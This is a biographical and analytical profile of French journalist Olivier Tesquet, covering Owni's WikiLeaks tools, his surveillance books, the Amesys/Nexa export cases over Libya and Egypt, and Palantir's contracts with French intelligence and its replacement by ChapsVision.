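# Olivier Tesquet: career, investigations and books of a French surveillance journalist

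## From Owni to Télérama: career, WikiLeaks books and present role

Olivier Tesquet is a French journalist who writes about the effects of technology on society, especially surveillance. He covers the companies that sell monitoring tools, the states that buy them and the people being watched. He works for Télérama, a Paris weekly on culture and television. He has reported on Amesys, a French company that sold an interception system, and published two books on the trade in personal data, in 2020 and 2021. He and the journalist Nastasia Hadjadji then wrote *Apocalypse nerds* (2025), a political essay on the American technology elite around Donald Trump. His first subject was WikiLeaks, which Julian Assange founded in 2006 to publish leaked documents. Tesquet covered it while working at Owni, a small French news site that had done a job for Assange.

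Tesquet's 2011 author biography, which a bookseller carries with one of his e-books, is the best guide to his early years. He was 24 then, so he was born in 1986 or 1987. He had a diploma in journalism and a master's degree in geopolitics from the University of Paris-VIII, and he had already worked for the culture magazine Technikart, for Slate.fr, the French edition of the American online magazine Slate, and for Owni. The biography has no dates for these jobs, but Owni only started in March 2009, so he can't have spent much more than two years there by then.

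It is less clear when he left Owni. According to the biography, he was already at Télérama, covering media and the internet, but the sales summary of the same e-book, Tesquet's *WikiLeaks: A True Account* (Owni, 7 June 2011), still describes him as "journalist at OWNI.fr". Probably both are right about different moments. The summary covers the months he spent reporting, and the biography gives the post he held once the book was finished. If so, he had moved to Télérama by about the middle of 2011, but no source gives a more exact date.

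### Owni and its work for WikiLeaks

Owni's name was a play on *ovni*, the French for UFO. Sylvain Lapoix, a journalist who joined in September 2010, recalled in cafebabel's *Profile* of the site that it grew out of a web agency called 22 Mars and began as a reaction to Hadopi, the 2009 French law against illegal downloading. He described the early Owni as a cross between a social network and a participatory news outlet. It became known for data journalism, which draws on large sets of records and often gives readers a tool to explore them. Journalists and developers worked side by side, and Owni sold some of what they built to other media companies. It also relied on volunteers. For one project, members of a French Linux forum spent three months typing in the addresses of 15,000 polling stations, because the official lists existed only as poor-quality PDFs.

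In July 2010 WikiLeaks released about 92,000 US military documents on the war in Afghanistan, and within days Owni had built an application for reading them. Readers could filter the incidents by country and category, or see only those in which civilians, allies or enemies were killed or wounded. Clicking an incident showed the raw text, a map and a table of the details. Online Journalism Blog's *A War Logs interactive* (2010), a review from the same week, identified the comment function as the key to the project because it let readers add to the documents.

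On 8 October 2010, Owni received an email from Sunshine Press, a name under which WikiLeaks operated, with an "urgent request" for the team behind the Afghan application. This comes from Owni's own article, extracts of which a user saved on Pearltrees, a bookmarking site. Three days later the team met Assange in London. WikiLeaks had a second set of files of the same kind, from Iraq, and wanted a similar tool. The team asked whether the new release would draw the same criticism as the first, over the names of informants. They then signed non-disclosure agreements and started work before leaving the studio.

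Owni set four conditions, which Poynter (2010), an American journalism institute, quoted two days after the release:

- The team would have six days and a free hand in development.
- It would see nothing of the data before the official release, beyond what the technical work required.
- It would know for certain that several newsrooms were working on the files and that sensitive information had come out of them.
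- Somebody else would host the application.

The last condition came from French law. Owni understood a January 2010 supreme court ruling to mean that hosts were responsible for everything on their servers, and the team expected the police to demand a takedown within hours. WikiLeaks suggested its own host, the Swedish company Bahnhof, which kept its servers in a nuclear shelter.

The second and third conditions were in tension. Owni had agreed not to read the files, so it could not check what editors had removed from them. It had to trust WikiLeaks' word and the newsrooms' care that the release would put no lives at risk. Owni was fairly open about this, writing that it would "probably" have turned the job down without the assurance.

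WikiLeaks released the nearly 400,000 Iraq documents on Friday 22 October 2010. Readers rated each report in Owni's application, and those they found most interesting rose to the top. Software tagged every document by subject so that readers could find related incidents. Contributors also earned points under their own names, an idea Owni took from the Guardian, which had asked its readers to sift British MPs' expenses claims. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, the site's data journalist, said that some people had collected thousands of points. He thought the size of the database was the easy part, and that it was harder to design something the public could understand.

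In Lapoix's slightly different account two years later, Assange made contact after Owni had built an interface for "telegrams", which sounds like the American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks only began publishing those at the end of November 2010, so the October accounts, which point to the Afghan files, are more reliable.

There is no good reason to credit Tesquet with either application. Kayser-Bril spoke for the project in public, and Tesquet's known part was to report on WikiLeaks. But his employer had worked for WikiLeaks, had signed non-disclosure agreements with it, and later published his e-book about it. That connection presumably helped him get access to Assange's circle, and it is also a reason to read what he wrote with some care.

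Owni had no advertising or subscriptions and cost €90,000 a month to run, according to *French news site Owni asks users for funding ideas*, a report published after the site had put itself up for sale and opened a wiki for readers' suggestions. It closed on 21 December 2012. Lapoix said that Owni had tried to support the newsroom by selling applications and e-books, but that the e-book market was still too immature to pay for an editorial team. Tesquet's WikiLeaks e-books were part of that attempt, though he had left by the time the site closed.

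### The WikiLeaks books

Max Milo published Tesquet's first book, *Comprendre WikiLeaks* ("Understanding WikiLeaks"), in May 2011. The 128-page guide is also credited to Aleksi Cavaillez. The publisher's English description consists mostly of nine questions. Eight are about the organisation and the problems it raised for democracy, journalism and the law, including how it came about and with what means, how its team works, whether it is a new model for journalism, and what influence it really has and where its limits are. The other is about who Assange "really" is.

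Max Milo also presented Tesquet as someone in contact with Assange's teams who had followed WikiLeaks since its inception. The claim of contact fits with what Owni had been doing. But WikiLeaks dates from 2006, when Tesquet was about 19 or 20, so he may well have read about it as a student but can hardly have been reporting on it from the beginning.

Owni sold the same book in French as an e-book under a different title, *La véritable histoire de WikiLeaks* ("The True Story of WikiLeaks"). The English e-book, published in the OWNIbasics series in June 2011, looks like a translation, given its title and date. Owni pitched the book quite differently than Max Milo did. Owni's summary opens by presenting Assange as either an angel of press freedom or the demonic head of a dangerous band of hackers, and quotes a critic who suggested he was "worse than the Stasi". It then promises the story of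 the people involved, their ideology and their form of activism, from a reporter who had followed "Assange's clan from London to Berlin" for months.

Neither publisher committed Tesquet to a verdict on Assange. In its summary, Owni is somewhat warm towards the movement, calling its members enthusiastic, and cites the courtship of WikiLeaks by the New York Times, Der Spiegel, the Guardian and Le Monde as proof that the media landscape had changed for good. But Owni also says that the reporting would correct misconceptions "for better or for worse", and Max Milo had included the limits of WikiLeaks in its list of questions. Sales copy is limited evidence, but it suggests that Tesquet wanted to explain Assange and had not committed to defending him.

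Tesquet returned to the subject in *Dans la tête de Julian Assange* ("Inside Julian Assange's Head"), a 2020 book written with the journalist Guillaume Ledit. By then Assange was in Belmarsh prison in London, fighting extradition to the United States, where prosecutors had charged him over secret documents. These included the Afghan and Iraq war logs, which Owni had helped the public to read. Judging by the titles, the focus had shifted from the organisation, the subject of the 2011 guide, to Assange himself.

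### Télérama and public appearances

Télérama is a somewhat unexpected place for an investigative reporter on surveillance. The magazine dates from 1947, takes its name from a contraction of *Télévision-Radio-Cinéma*, and has belonged to the Le Monde group since 2003. Its circulation was about 480,000 in 2020, which gave Tesquet a much larger and more general readership than he had at Owni. He first covered media and the internet at Télérama, which was close to the magazine's usual subject matter. But his 2011 biography already lists civil liberties and surveillance among his subjects, along with the development of new media, so he had this specialism before he took the investigative post.

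He now works in the magazine's investigations unit (*cellule enquêtes*). The most recent dated description of him in that post is from 19 January 2026, in the introduction to *L'avenir du technofascisme*, an interview with Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026). There is no record of when he changed desks. He was at the weekly by 2011 and had worked in three other newsrooms by the age of 24.

Tesquet seems to have kept a habit from the WikiLeaks period of going to the places where the people he writes about meet. In the January 2026 interview he mentioned a recent trip to Brussels for Battle for the Soul of Europe, a conference of far-right parties organised by the Belgian branch of a think tank that, he said, Viktor Orbán's Hungary finances. His impression was that the people there feared decline but meant to stay inside the European Union and weaken it from within. Some years earlier he had visited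 Milipol, a large international security fair, and noticed how many defence companies were advertising sensors, drones and cameras for city streets.

Tesquet mentions the Milipol visit in *Reading List*, a set of annotated recommendations he made during the Covid-19 pandemic for The Syllabus, a site that asks guests to pick out articles and academic work. His choices range from a doctoral thesis on the fear of crime and a history of the officials who policed dirt in medieval Bologna to several pieces on Palantir, the American data-analysis company. He also wrote that the French Parliament had recently asked him to take part in a hearing on Palantir. He is the only source for the invitation, but it would mean that legislators had begun to treat him as an expert.

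His television work is harder to date. ScreenSearch's *Olivier Tesquet*, an entry in an automatically compiled film database, lists him under 2023 as a guest on the programme *En société* and as an interviewee in the documentary *Cybersurveillance, un impact planétaire*. That is presumably the year the documentary was released, but it may only be the year the series *En société* began.

Tesquet's appearances with firm dates cluster around the publication of *Apocalypse nerds* in September 2025, and he made them with Hadjadji. On the morning of 28 September they spoke in a yurt at the Bains des Pâquis, Geneva's public lakeside baths, as part of a philosophy series with free admission, according to the host's announcement, AUBP's *How technofascists took power* (2025). On 8 October they had a two-hour evening slot at the Michèle Firk café-bookshop in Montreuil, just outside Paris. In its notice,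 OpenAgenda's *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"* (2025), the bookshop told regulars not to be surprised by the topic, as Tesquet had long worked on surveillance technologies.

The pair were also guests on episode 60 of the podcast *Minuit dans le siècle*, titled *Le techno-fascisme, stade suprême du capitalisme ?* (roughly, "Technofascism, the highest stage of capitalism?"), which adapts Lenin's phrase about imperialism. The podcast's platform, Spectre, is funded by donations and describes its programmes as critical and militant. The host introduced the book as an important one. Montreuil and the podcast were sympathetic settings for a book that attacks Silicon Valley from the left. The January 2026 interview was more challenging, because Jean-Louis Missika and Henri Verdier praised the research but several times offered the pair a different reading of events.

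## The Amesys and Nexa investigation

On 5 July 2017, Tesquet reported in Télérama that a French surveillance company already under investigation for equipping Muammar Gaddafi's Libya had later sold a similar system to Egypt. Rights groups took the matter to prosecutors, and by the end of the year a second criminal investigation was under way in Paris. It was still open in 2026.

### Libya and the Eagle system

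The Libyan part of the story was public well before Tesquet's article. In August 2011, as Gaddafi's regime was falling, two Wall Street Journal reporters visited one of its surveillance centres. They found paper documents, but the servers had gone. WikiLeaks also published revelations that year about the supplier, Amesys. Amesys then acknowledged a deal with Libya, according to a report by the broadcaster RFI carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The contract dated from 2007, and the system was called Eagle. In *Predator Files*, the Mediapart reporters Philippin and Suc describe it as the first system that could monitor the internet across a whole country.

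Eagle worked on the network, so the Libyans did not need to get into anyone's phone or computer. A sensor intercepted internet traffic, which moves in packets, small blocks of data that each carry an address and some content. Amesys used deep packet inspection, which reads the content as well as the address. Software then processed and analysed the collected data so that an operator could look for a particular person.

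With Cerebro, the later version of Eagle, an operator can start from a target's email address or phone number and follow that person's electronic communications in real time, according to a press report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French technology firm Nexa indicted for "complicity in torture and enforced disappearances"* (2021). The Libyan security services also seem to have tracked people by such identifiers. Some of their archives, which the French investigating judge added to the court file in February 2015, show them watching activists and opponents by email address and other identifiers, according to the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), a Paris-based organisation that brought the case.

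It is less clear how much an operator sees, but in Libya it probably included the text of messages. One Libyan told the judge that his interrogators had asked about the content of electronic communications from before his arrest. Libyan agents had arrested and tortured him at the end of 2009, more than a year before the uprising, which led FIDH to think that Eagle was in use by then. His testimony is consistent with what deep packet inspection can do, but it doesn't prove that the messages came from Eagle, since police can also get them from a seized computer or an informer.

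Nexa, which later sold the technology, describes the Egyptian version much more narrowly. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nexa Technologies' response* (2024), the company maintained that it had supplied a "passive telecom solution" that extracted only metadata, showing which IP address (the number that identifies a connection) was in contact with which server. By this account, an Egyptian operator could see that someone had connected to a mail service but could not read the mail or see a precise location.

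Nexa has a point about the word "spyware", which much of the press has used for Cerebro. Spyware normally means software that infects a device, whereas Cerebro monitors a network. But metadata can still reveal a lot. Nexa sold French investigators a component codenamed Jasmine, which identified the people a target was in contact with, and the dates, even when the target used an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. Philippin and Suc also report that the gendarmes who investigated for the judges thought Nexa had played down its products when it applied for licences. The gendarmes found that a 2017 application for a sensor that fed Cerebro didn't mention its maximum capability.

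### The sale to Egypt

Tesquet continued to follow the company after the Libyan scandal. In a passage FIDH later quoted in translation, he reported that Amesys had "changed its name and shareholder" to do business with Egypt's new rulers while the French state looked on. The sale took place in March 2014, eight months after the coup that brought General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi to power. By then, French judges had been investigating the Libyan contract for more than a year.

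Philippin and Suc later described how the change was made, using confidential documents and testimony from the court file. Stéphane Salies, a senior executive at Amesys, bought the Eagle technology, renamed it Cerebro and put it in a new company, Nexa, which took on most of the existing staff. Plath, a German maker of radio systems, had a 30% stake. Salies also set up a sister company in Dubai, Advanced Middle East Systems (AMES), which could export without a French licence.

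"Changed its name" is a fair summary, but not quite exact. Nexa insists that it had nothing to do with the Libyan sale. It wrote that the seller was Amesys, which now belongs to the technology group Atos under the name Advantix. That appears to be correct under company law, and the French judges charged Amesys over Libya and Nexa over Egypt. But Nexa had the same technology, much of the same staff and some of the same managers as Amesys, and Tesquet's story was about this continuity.

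*Egypt's arms deals*, an article on the Arab news site Raseef22, puts the combined value of the contracts of Nexa and Ercom-Suneris, another French supplier, at €26.4 million in 2014, and describes the United Arab Emirates as the middleman. It also suggests that Cerebro was one part of a larger purchase. Nexa's software covered the internet, Ercom-Suneris supplied phone tapping and geolocation, and Dassault Systèmes, a much bigger French software company, provided a tool for searching the results and connecting them to Egypt's national database.

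Télérama also covered the Ercom deal, about eight months after Tesquet's article, according to SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut. Télérama's anonymous sources said that Egyptian military intelligence could use the tools to intercept calls and text messages or locate a target. It isn't clear that Tesquet wrote this second report. Nexa denied ever providing mass wiretapping or geolocation, and told its critics to ask Suneris and Thales, the defence group, about such products. The division of labour between the suppliers makes this denial convincing for phone calls, but it is much less convincing for the internet, because Cerebro was designed to collect traffic on a large scale.

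### The role of the French state

France controls exports of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military or security uses. The 2017 Télérama article reported that officials had stayed silent on the company's application. FIDH's *Sale of surveillance equipment to Egypt by French company Amesys* (2017), a press release published the same day as the article, treated the silence as a "blessing". Nexa has since said that the sale went through French export control "and was not denied". Nexa means this as a defence, but it also confirms one of Tesquet's main points, that nobody in the French government stopped the sale.

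If AMES, the Dubai company, could export without a licence, it is odd that anyone applied for one, and the published accounts do not make clear which company needed permission for what. Salies told the gendarmes that the French authorities, mainly the foreign intelligence service (DGSE), knew about AMES and had not objected. A document found in a search partly supports him by showing that the economy ministry, which handles export licences, knew of the new company and did not oppose it. The state does seem to have been able to object, since notes that a Nexa executive made in 2015 and 2016 suggest that the DGSE advised against selling Cerebro to Pakistan's secret services.

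The documents that Philippin and Suc obtained point to a much closer relationship than Télérama had described. French ministries and intelligence services signed contracts worth at least €11 million with Nexa between 2014 and 2020, while judges were investigating the Libyan deal and then the Egyptian one. The contracts included a €2 million order from the defence ministry for equipment that intercepts mobile phones. Olivier Bohbot, Nexa's second-in-command, had a meeting at the DGSE's headquarters on 7 June 2021, eight days before gendarmes arrested him.

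The relationship went back to Libya. Several witnesses said that the DGSE had asked another French company, Qosmos, to provide the sensor that Eagle needed. Renaud Roques, an executive at the group, told the judge that the DGSE had also designed a backdoor into the Libyan system that let it see the list of targets. A young Amesys engineer recalled that the DGSE had urgently summoned him in March 2011, when Western forces intervened, to hand over the coordinates of the three Eagle sites. He thought the purpose was to bomb them, and one of the buildings was later destroyed.

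I would not put the same weight on all of this.

The evidence for the contracts comes largely from Nexa's own records and is fairly solid. The claim of hidden access rests on testimony, and an executive of a company suspected of complicity in torture has an interest in showing that the state was involved. Two former employees also told the gendarmes about a backdoor, but they said it gave Amesys access. Roques got three former DGSE engineers to testify anonymously, but they refused to discuss the backdoor, citing official secrecy. The DGSE did not answer Mediapart's questions.

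### The court cases

On the day the article came out, FIDH and its French member, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), asked the authorities to extend the Libyan investigation to Egypt. Tesquet also appeared at a press conference at FIDH's headquarters. This put him close to one side of a legal dispute, which is a reason to distinguish his findings from the groups' accusations. He had reported a sale, a corporate reshuffle and the administration's silence. FIDH and LDH asked prosecutors to treat the sale as a crime, filing a complaint on 9 November 2017 for complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. Prosecutors opened a judicial investigation that December.

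This was much quicker than in the Libyan case. FIDH and LDH had filed their complaint in that case in October 2011, but the Paris prosecutor's office opposed an investigation, then appealed when a judge decided to open one. The appeal court allowed the investigation in January 2013. Five Libyans testified that summer, and the man arrested in 2009 testified in December 2015. In May 2017, five weeks before Tesquet's article, the judges made Amesys an "assisted witness", a French status between an ordinary witness and a suspect facing charges.

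The judges brought charges in both cases in the summer of 2021. In France this step (*mise en examen*) comes during an investigation and does not necessarily lead to a trial. In the Libya case, they charged Amesys, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. In the Egypt case, they charged four Nexa executives and employees with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances, and then the company itself. The 2021 press report dates the charge against Nexa to 12 October, while *UJAR 2024* (2024), a yearly review of such cases by the Swiss organisation TRIAL International, gives September. The judges were also looking into sales to Saudi Arabia, according to SecurityWeek.

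In November 2022 the Paris appeal court upheld the charges against Amesys and its two executives, but dropped those against the two employees. On 14 December it dropped every charge in the Egyptian case, for lack of sufficient evidence according to TRIAL International. AFP's *Charges dropped against French company over Egypt spyware* (2022) reported that lawyers for FIDH called this a "major disappointment". The court left the investigation open, and the judges still had to find out whether they could show a link between the use of Cerebro and the repression of Sisi's opponents.

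Nexa says the court dropped the charges because Cerebro collected only metadata, the sale had gone through export control, and the Egyptians had replaced the system around 2019. This overstates the ruling, because the court found the evidence insufficient, which does not mean it found the product harmless. The court would probably not have continued the investigation if it had accepted the whole defence.

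Access to evidence probably explains much of the difference between the two rulings. Gaddafi's fall opened his security archives and allowed victims to speak. Sisi is still in power, so French judges are unlikely to get his security services' files, and Egyptians who testify may put themselves or their families at risk. In October 2023 the judges heard a key witness on the alleged link between the technology and the crimes, but the Egyptian investigation was still going on when TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* came out in April 2026. Nexa says it stopped its activities in 2022.

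The Libyan case is closer to a decision. In 2023 the judges refused requests from the defence and the prosecutor for further work, including an expert analysis of what Eagle could do, but the appeal court partly overruled them. The judges appointed an expert in February 2024, received the analysis in March 2025 and completed their investigation on 18 September 2025. The prosecutor then had to recommend a trial, a dismissal or more investigation, but the judges would make the final choice. As of the April 2026 review, they had not announced a decision, and no court had ruled on whether Amesys was complicit in torture.

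## The surveillance economy: two books and the case of Palantir

Amesys and Nexa sold their equipment directly to governments. Tesquet's two books on surveillance cover a wider trade, in which companies collect data about ordinary people for commercial reasons and states later find uses for it. He had also been investigating Palantir since at least 2017, and his view of the company has hardened a good deal.

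### *À la trace*

Tesquet's *À la trace* (roughly, "Tracked"; 2019) reached bookshops in January 2020. He presented it as the product of ten years spent mapping the "new territories of surveillance", and as a manual for people who think they have nothing to hide. He argues that surveillance devices are now so common that people no longer notice them. His examples range from smart cameras in the Chinese region of Xinjiang to voice assistants in living rooms and Facebook profiles. In his view, they all turn people's experiences into signals that somebody else can exploit.

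Maryse Artiguelong, vice-president of the LDH, listed more of the actors in *A la trace* (2020), her review for Hommes & Libertés. They include employers who made some workers get chips implanted under their skin, web platforms, intelligence agencies and the French state with its identity files. The historical part of the book starts with the booklet that French workers had to carry from 1781, then covers the police's body-measurement cards for repeat offenders, a 1912 identity booklet for Roma and other travelling people, and the identity card that Pétain's government imposed on everyone in 1940. Tesquet argues that the most vulnerable people were the first to live under such controls. Artiguelong recommended the book without reservation, but she was hardly a neutral reviewer, since the LDH had filed a criminal complaint after Tesquet's Egypt story.

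The book recounts the history of Safari, a 1970s plan by the French administration to link a large number of its files on individuals. Citizens objected, which led to a data protection law, *Informatique et libertés*, and a regulator to enforce it, the CNIL. (Artiguelong dates Safari to 1977, which is probably too late, since Le Monde exposed the plan in 1974 and the law dates from January 1978.) Tesquet then takes the story up to TES, a central file of people with French identity cards and passports, which critics nicknamed the "file of honest people". The protest stopped Safari but didn't prevent the state from building a very large file decades later. TES differs from Safari, though, in that it centralises data from identity documents and doesn't connect files from across the administration.

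Commercial surveillance is harder to see, and later work by other journalists is a useful check on accounts of it. At a parliamentary hearing transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 12* (2026), Martin Untersinger of Le Monde explained under oath how data leave a phone. An app collects personal data, often including location, for advertising, and a pop-up window asks the user to agree to share them with the app's partners. There used to be ten or fifteen partners, but now there can be several hundred. Dozens of firms then swap, resell, alter and combine the data, and nobody can really follow where they go. Untersinger and his colleagues used samples from brokers to identify DGSE officers and people who protect the French president by tracing them to their homes and workplaces.

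*WhereUAt*, a project by the regulator CNIL on re-identifying people from location data, found 5 million unique phone identifiers in a single database. About 800,000 of them had enough location points to retrace the phone's movements.

For the last stage, use by the state, Artiguelong mentions the American National Security Agency (NSA). Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the agency had access to data held by Facebook, Apple and Google. It got the data from the platforms, not from a broker, so neither example covers every stage from collection through sale to state use. But an intelligence service can presumably get from a broker whatever a newspaper can.

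The back cover of Tesquet's *À la trace* calls people "consenting agents" of their own confinement. But European law requires consent to be free and informed, and Untersinger told the deputies that the data held by brokers obviously do not meet this standard and that the whole market therefore rests on a clear breach of the law. If he is right, most people have not meaningfully consented, and enforcing the existing law would help them more than giving them a manual.

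### Selling surveillance during the pandemic

Tesquet's *État d'urgence technologique* (2021) ("Technological State of Emergency"), a much shorter book, followed a year later. He saw Covid-19 as a worldwide demonstration of the devices he had just described. Security firms of all sizes turned to tracking the sick, which he considered an even more powerful lever than the fight against terrorism. He also suggested that "mass surveillance" might be the wrong thing to fear, and proposed "massification of surveillance" instead, by which he seems to mean many separate tools that people gradually come to regard as normal.

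Artiguelong also reviewed this book in Droits & Libertés' *Convois* (2021), a page of short notices. According to her, NSO, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, supplied its government with a tool called Landmark to locate patients and track the epidemic. Other companies sold wristbands that beeped when two wearers came too close, or software for watching employees working from home. Tesquet worried about a ratchet effect, in which the tools would outlast the emergency and a far-right government might one day inherit them.

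French police drones are a fairly good example of the ratchet. Police flew them to enforce the lockdown, and in autumn 2020 a "global security" bill proposed to let police use them to film gatherings. Tesquet asked in Libération (2021) whether the middle of a lockdown was the best time to discuss which freedoms people were ready to give up. The Constitutional Council struck down the drone provisions in May 2021, but Parliament passed a version with more safeguards in January 2022.

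Smart cameras are a less clear case. During the pandemic, some checked whether people wore masks and kept their distance. The Observatoire des multinationales, a French organisation that monitors large companies, also concluded that the pandemic had given credibility to a marginal technology. France later authorised a trial of automated analysis of camera footage for the 2024 Olympics, but the Games were a strong reason in themselves, so it is hard to tell how much the pandemic contributed.

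The British health service, the NHS, is probably his best example. Tesquet told French deputies in March 2021 that its pandemic contract with Palantir started at a symbolic £1, rose to £1 million and then reached £23 million (official transcript, Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 48*, 2021). Campaign groups went to court to find out how the company had won it. In 2023 NHS England awarded a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million. Artiguelong wrote that Britain had handed Palantir its testing and tracing "in exchange for the data of all its subjects". Tesquet was more careful, saying a month after the book came out that he already knew Palantir had no access to the health data as such.

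Artiguelong raised no objections to the second book either. Fabrice Brégier, who as president of Palantir France had a product to sell, made the public-health case for these tools. He told the same hearing that anonymised data let epidemiologists follow an epidemic in real time, down to the neighbourhood, and that officials could redirect vaccines and hospital resources as soon as one region got worse. This argument is serious because a government that can't see where the virus is spreading may have to lock everyone down, which also severely restricts liberty.

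Brégier's account of privacy was less convincing. He said Palantir's platforms held no personal data, but also that databases identified in advance who was due for vaccination, so somebody must have held their names. Olivier Laurelli, co-founder of the investigative site Reflets.info, added that South Korean police had used Covid data in criminal inquiries despite the authorities' promise that this would never happen. Brégier, whose company was not involved, agreed the risk was real and said it was a matter for Korean law.

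The word "massification" also covers very different tools. An app that warns its user about a contact requires much less of people than a system that makes them send selfies to prove they are at home, and the health benefits of each need to be weighed separately.

### The hearing of 25 March 2021

Palantir had asked to appear before the deputies, who were studying "digital sovereignty", roughly a country's control over the technology it depends on. Philippe Latombe chaired the session and heard Brégier, a former chief operating officer of Airbus, together with Tesquet and Laurelli.

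Brégier presented Palantir as a small software company with about 2,500 employees. He said it sold licences, did not host its customers' data and never resold it. Its engineers saw data only when a customer asked for help, and those supporting French counter-terrorism work were French and had security clearance. He said customers had audited the software dozens or even hundreds of times without finding a flaw, and that the company refused to work in China or Russia.

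Tesquet accepted some of this. He agreed that Palantir did not make its money from personal data as Google or Facebook did, and later said that data theft was not his main fear. He raised the company's American loyalties, including early money from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, but he mainly asked what happens when a customer wants to leave. He said the New York police had been able to keep their own data but had struggled to recover their analysis of it, because Palantir invoked its intellectual property.

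Brégier replied that customers own everything they develop on the platform, that contracts guarantee this, and that a comparable platform could reuse the work. He did not discuss the New York dispute. Thomas Gassilloud, one of the deputies, also doubted that switching was so easy, given the training and integration the software requires.

Tesquet and Brégier could both be right, because a customer can own all its files and the code it has written and still lose the software that made them useful.

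They also disagreed about transparency. Tesquet had counted just over 1,000 Palantir patents, which he saw as obstacles to understanding the software, and compared its users to people eating a Michelin-starred dish without knowing the recipe. Patents are weak evidence for this, since an inventor has to publish the invention to get one. Laurelli argued more convincingly that auditors can't rule out a hidden access point without reading the source code. Brégier answered that customers could run security audits at any time, and that he did not object in principle to showing the code to competent people as long as nobody stole it.

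Latombe asked repeatedly whether FISA, the American foreign intelligence surveillance law, applied to Palantir. Brégier said the company could not hand over data under pressure from any authority, but admitted his answer was incomplete and promised a written one.

Tesquet told the deputies that he cared less about whether software was French than about whether people could trace how it worked. In his reading list for The Syllabus, he recalled the hearing as dull, with Brégier talking as if he were selling washing machines. He objected to a democracy subcontracting its political decisions to a company that owns the intellectual property in the tools behind them, though he wrote in the list that he did not think Palantir was "a private NSA".

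### "A theory of the state"

Tesquet went much further in a January 2026 interview that he and Hadjadji gave about *Apocalypse nerds*, saying that "Palantir is a theory of the state". He meant that Palantir's founders see the company as a model of what the state should become, largely automated and free of the delays of democratic debate.

Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder, once joked on Reddit that the company was not a front for the CIA, but that the CIA was a front for Palantir. At the 2021 hearing, Tesquet allowed that this might be a provocation, but in 2026 he took it as a sincere belief that the company encompasses the state. He had also become harsher about Alex Karp, the chief executive, whom he now called a second "bad cop" because Karp supported Donald Trump's tougher immigration policy.

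Tesquet's argument starts from a concern he already had in 2021, that police forces, intelligence services and large companies become dependent when they hand over their capacity for analysis, because they can't easily take it back. Palantir's contracts with the NHS, the New York police and the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, are real, and the New York dispute is a concrete example of the problem. In 2026 he imagined Palantir telling a departing customer that it would take its formula away and leave them with data they could no longer use. This dramatisation goes further than the dispute he had described to the deputies.

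He then argues that customers delegate decisions as well as analysis. His example is ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, where he says an algorithmic infrastructure picks targets, identifies threats and makes the operational decision. Nobody disputes that Palantir works for ICE. Brégier had told the deputies that many employees were unhappy about how the first Trump administration used the software, but that it was up to American courts and lawmakers to set the rules. A contract isn't evidence that officers have stopped deciding, though. Better evidence would be how often they reject the software's suggestions, and Tesquet offered none in the interview. It seems more likely that officers still decide but the software strongly influences whom they look at, which would be a considerable power in itself.

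Tesquet's claim that Palantir names enemies is the most interpretive part of his argument. He draws on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy, and says that Palantir constantly designates enemies, whether Palestinians or foreigners in the United States. Brégier said something similar in 2021, when he explained that Palantir's technology helped to identify threats for others to destroy, but he was describing a service to a sovereign state. Normally a government decides which groups to pursue, and the software helps it find individuals. To support his claim, Tesquet would need a case in which Palantir chose the group. He relies instead on Thiel's reading of political philosophy, which is evidence of what a founder hopes for but little evidence of what police officers do with the product.

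### The DGSI and ChapsVision

Five months after the interview, the French government announced that it would replace Palantir. The DGSI had turned to the company after the November 2015 attacks because no French equivalent existed, and had used it since 2016. In 2018 the agency's head was already talking about a French or European alternative, and a tender called OTDH followed, according to Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS* (2026). When Tesquet brought up OTDH at the hearing, Brégier interrupted him and said that in 2016 French companies had wanted around €500 million and three years to build a substitute, and that they still had nothing that worked. Estimates now put the cost of OTDH at about €40 million, which makes his figure look high, though the two projects may not cover the same work.

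Nine companies entered the tender and three remained in 2023. One of them, an Atos-Thales joint venture, then dropped out, reportedly because it had missed its targets. In December 2025 the DGSI extended Palantir's contract for three years to complete the transition. Palantir said at the time that the French authorities strictly controlled its role and that it was supporting the move to national autonomy.

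On 16 June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the DGSI would work with ChapsVision, a French company founded in 2019, and its platform Argonos. He did not want to depend on partners who could "turn off the tap", according to Le Grand Continent's *Qu'est-ce que ChapsVision, l'entreprise française retenue par Paris pour remplacer Palantir ?* (2026). Palantir denied that its contract was ending. Both statements can be true if the contract extension runs to its full term. In *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain*, Baba Aissa (2026) expected the changeover to take years.

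This history supports Tesquet on dependence, since the DGSI has spent at least eight years looking for an alternative to Palantir. But the reported delays had more to do with French suppliers than with Palantir holding on to anyone's analysis. Brégier had also said that France could replace his company once a French product was ready, and the move to Argonos will now test that promise. If the DGSI can transfer its past work without much loss, the New York dispute will look more like an exception, though the public may never learn the result because of the secrecy involved.

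Choosing ChapsVision as the new supplier addresses Lecornu's concern about foreign control, but does much less to address Tesquet's concern about opacity. ChapsVision also sells "ontology", which it describes as linking entities, events and contexts to give data meaning. In January, Tesquet had criticised Palantir's Ontology tool as an attempt to rewrite the world in a proprietary language. Argonos will also be used well beyond intelligence work. All French ministries should have access from 2028, and Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026) reported that it would equip much of the administration.

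ChapsVision is far smaller than Palantir, with 2024 revenue of €157 million against Palantir's $2.9 billion. It has grown largely by buying other companies, including suppliers of legal wiretapping. Problems in its wiretapping business badly hurt its 2025 results, according to Intelligence Online's *Plombé par la plateforme des interceptions judiciaires, ChapsVision mise sur Argonos* (2026), and it is now counting on Argonos for double-digit growth.

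## Apocalypse nerds: the argument about technofascism and its critics

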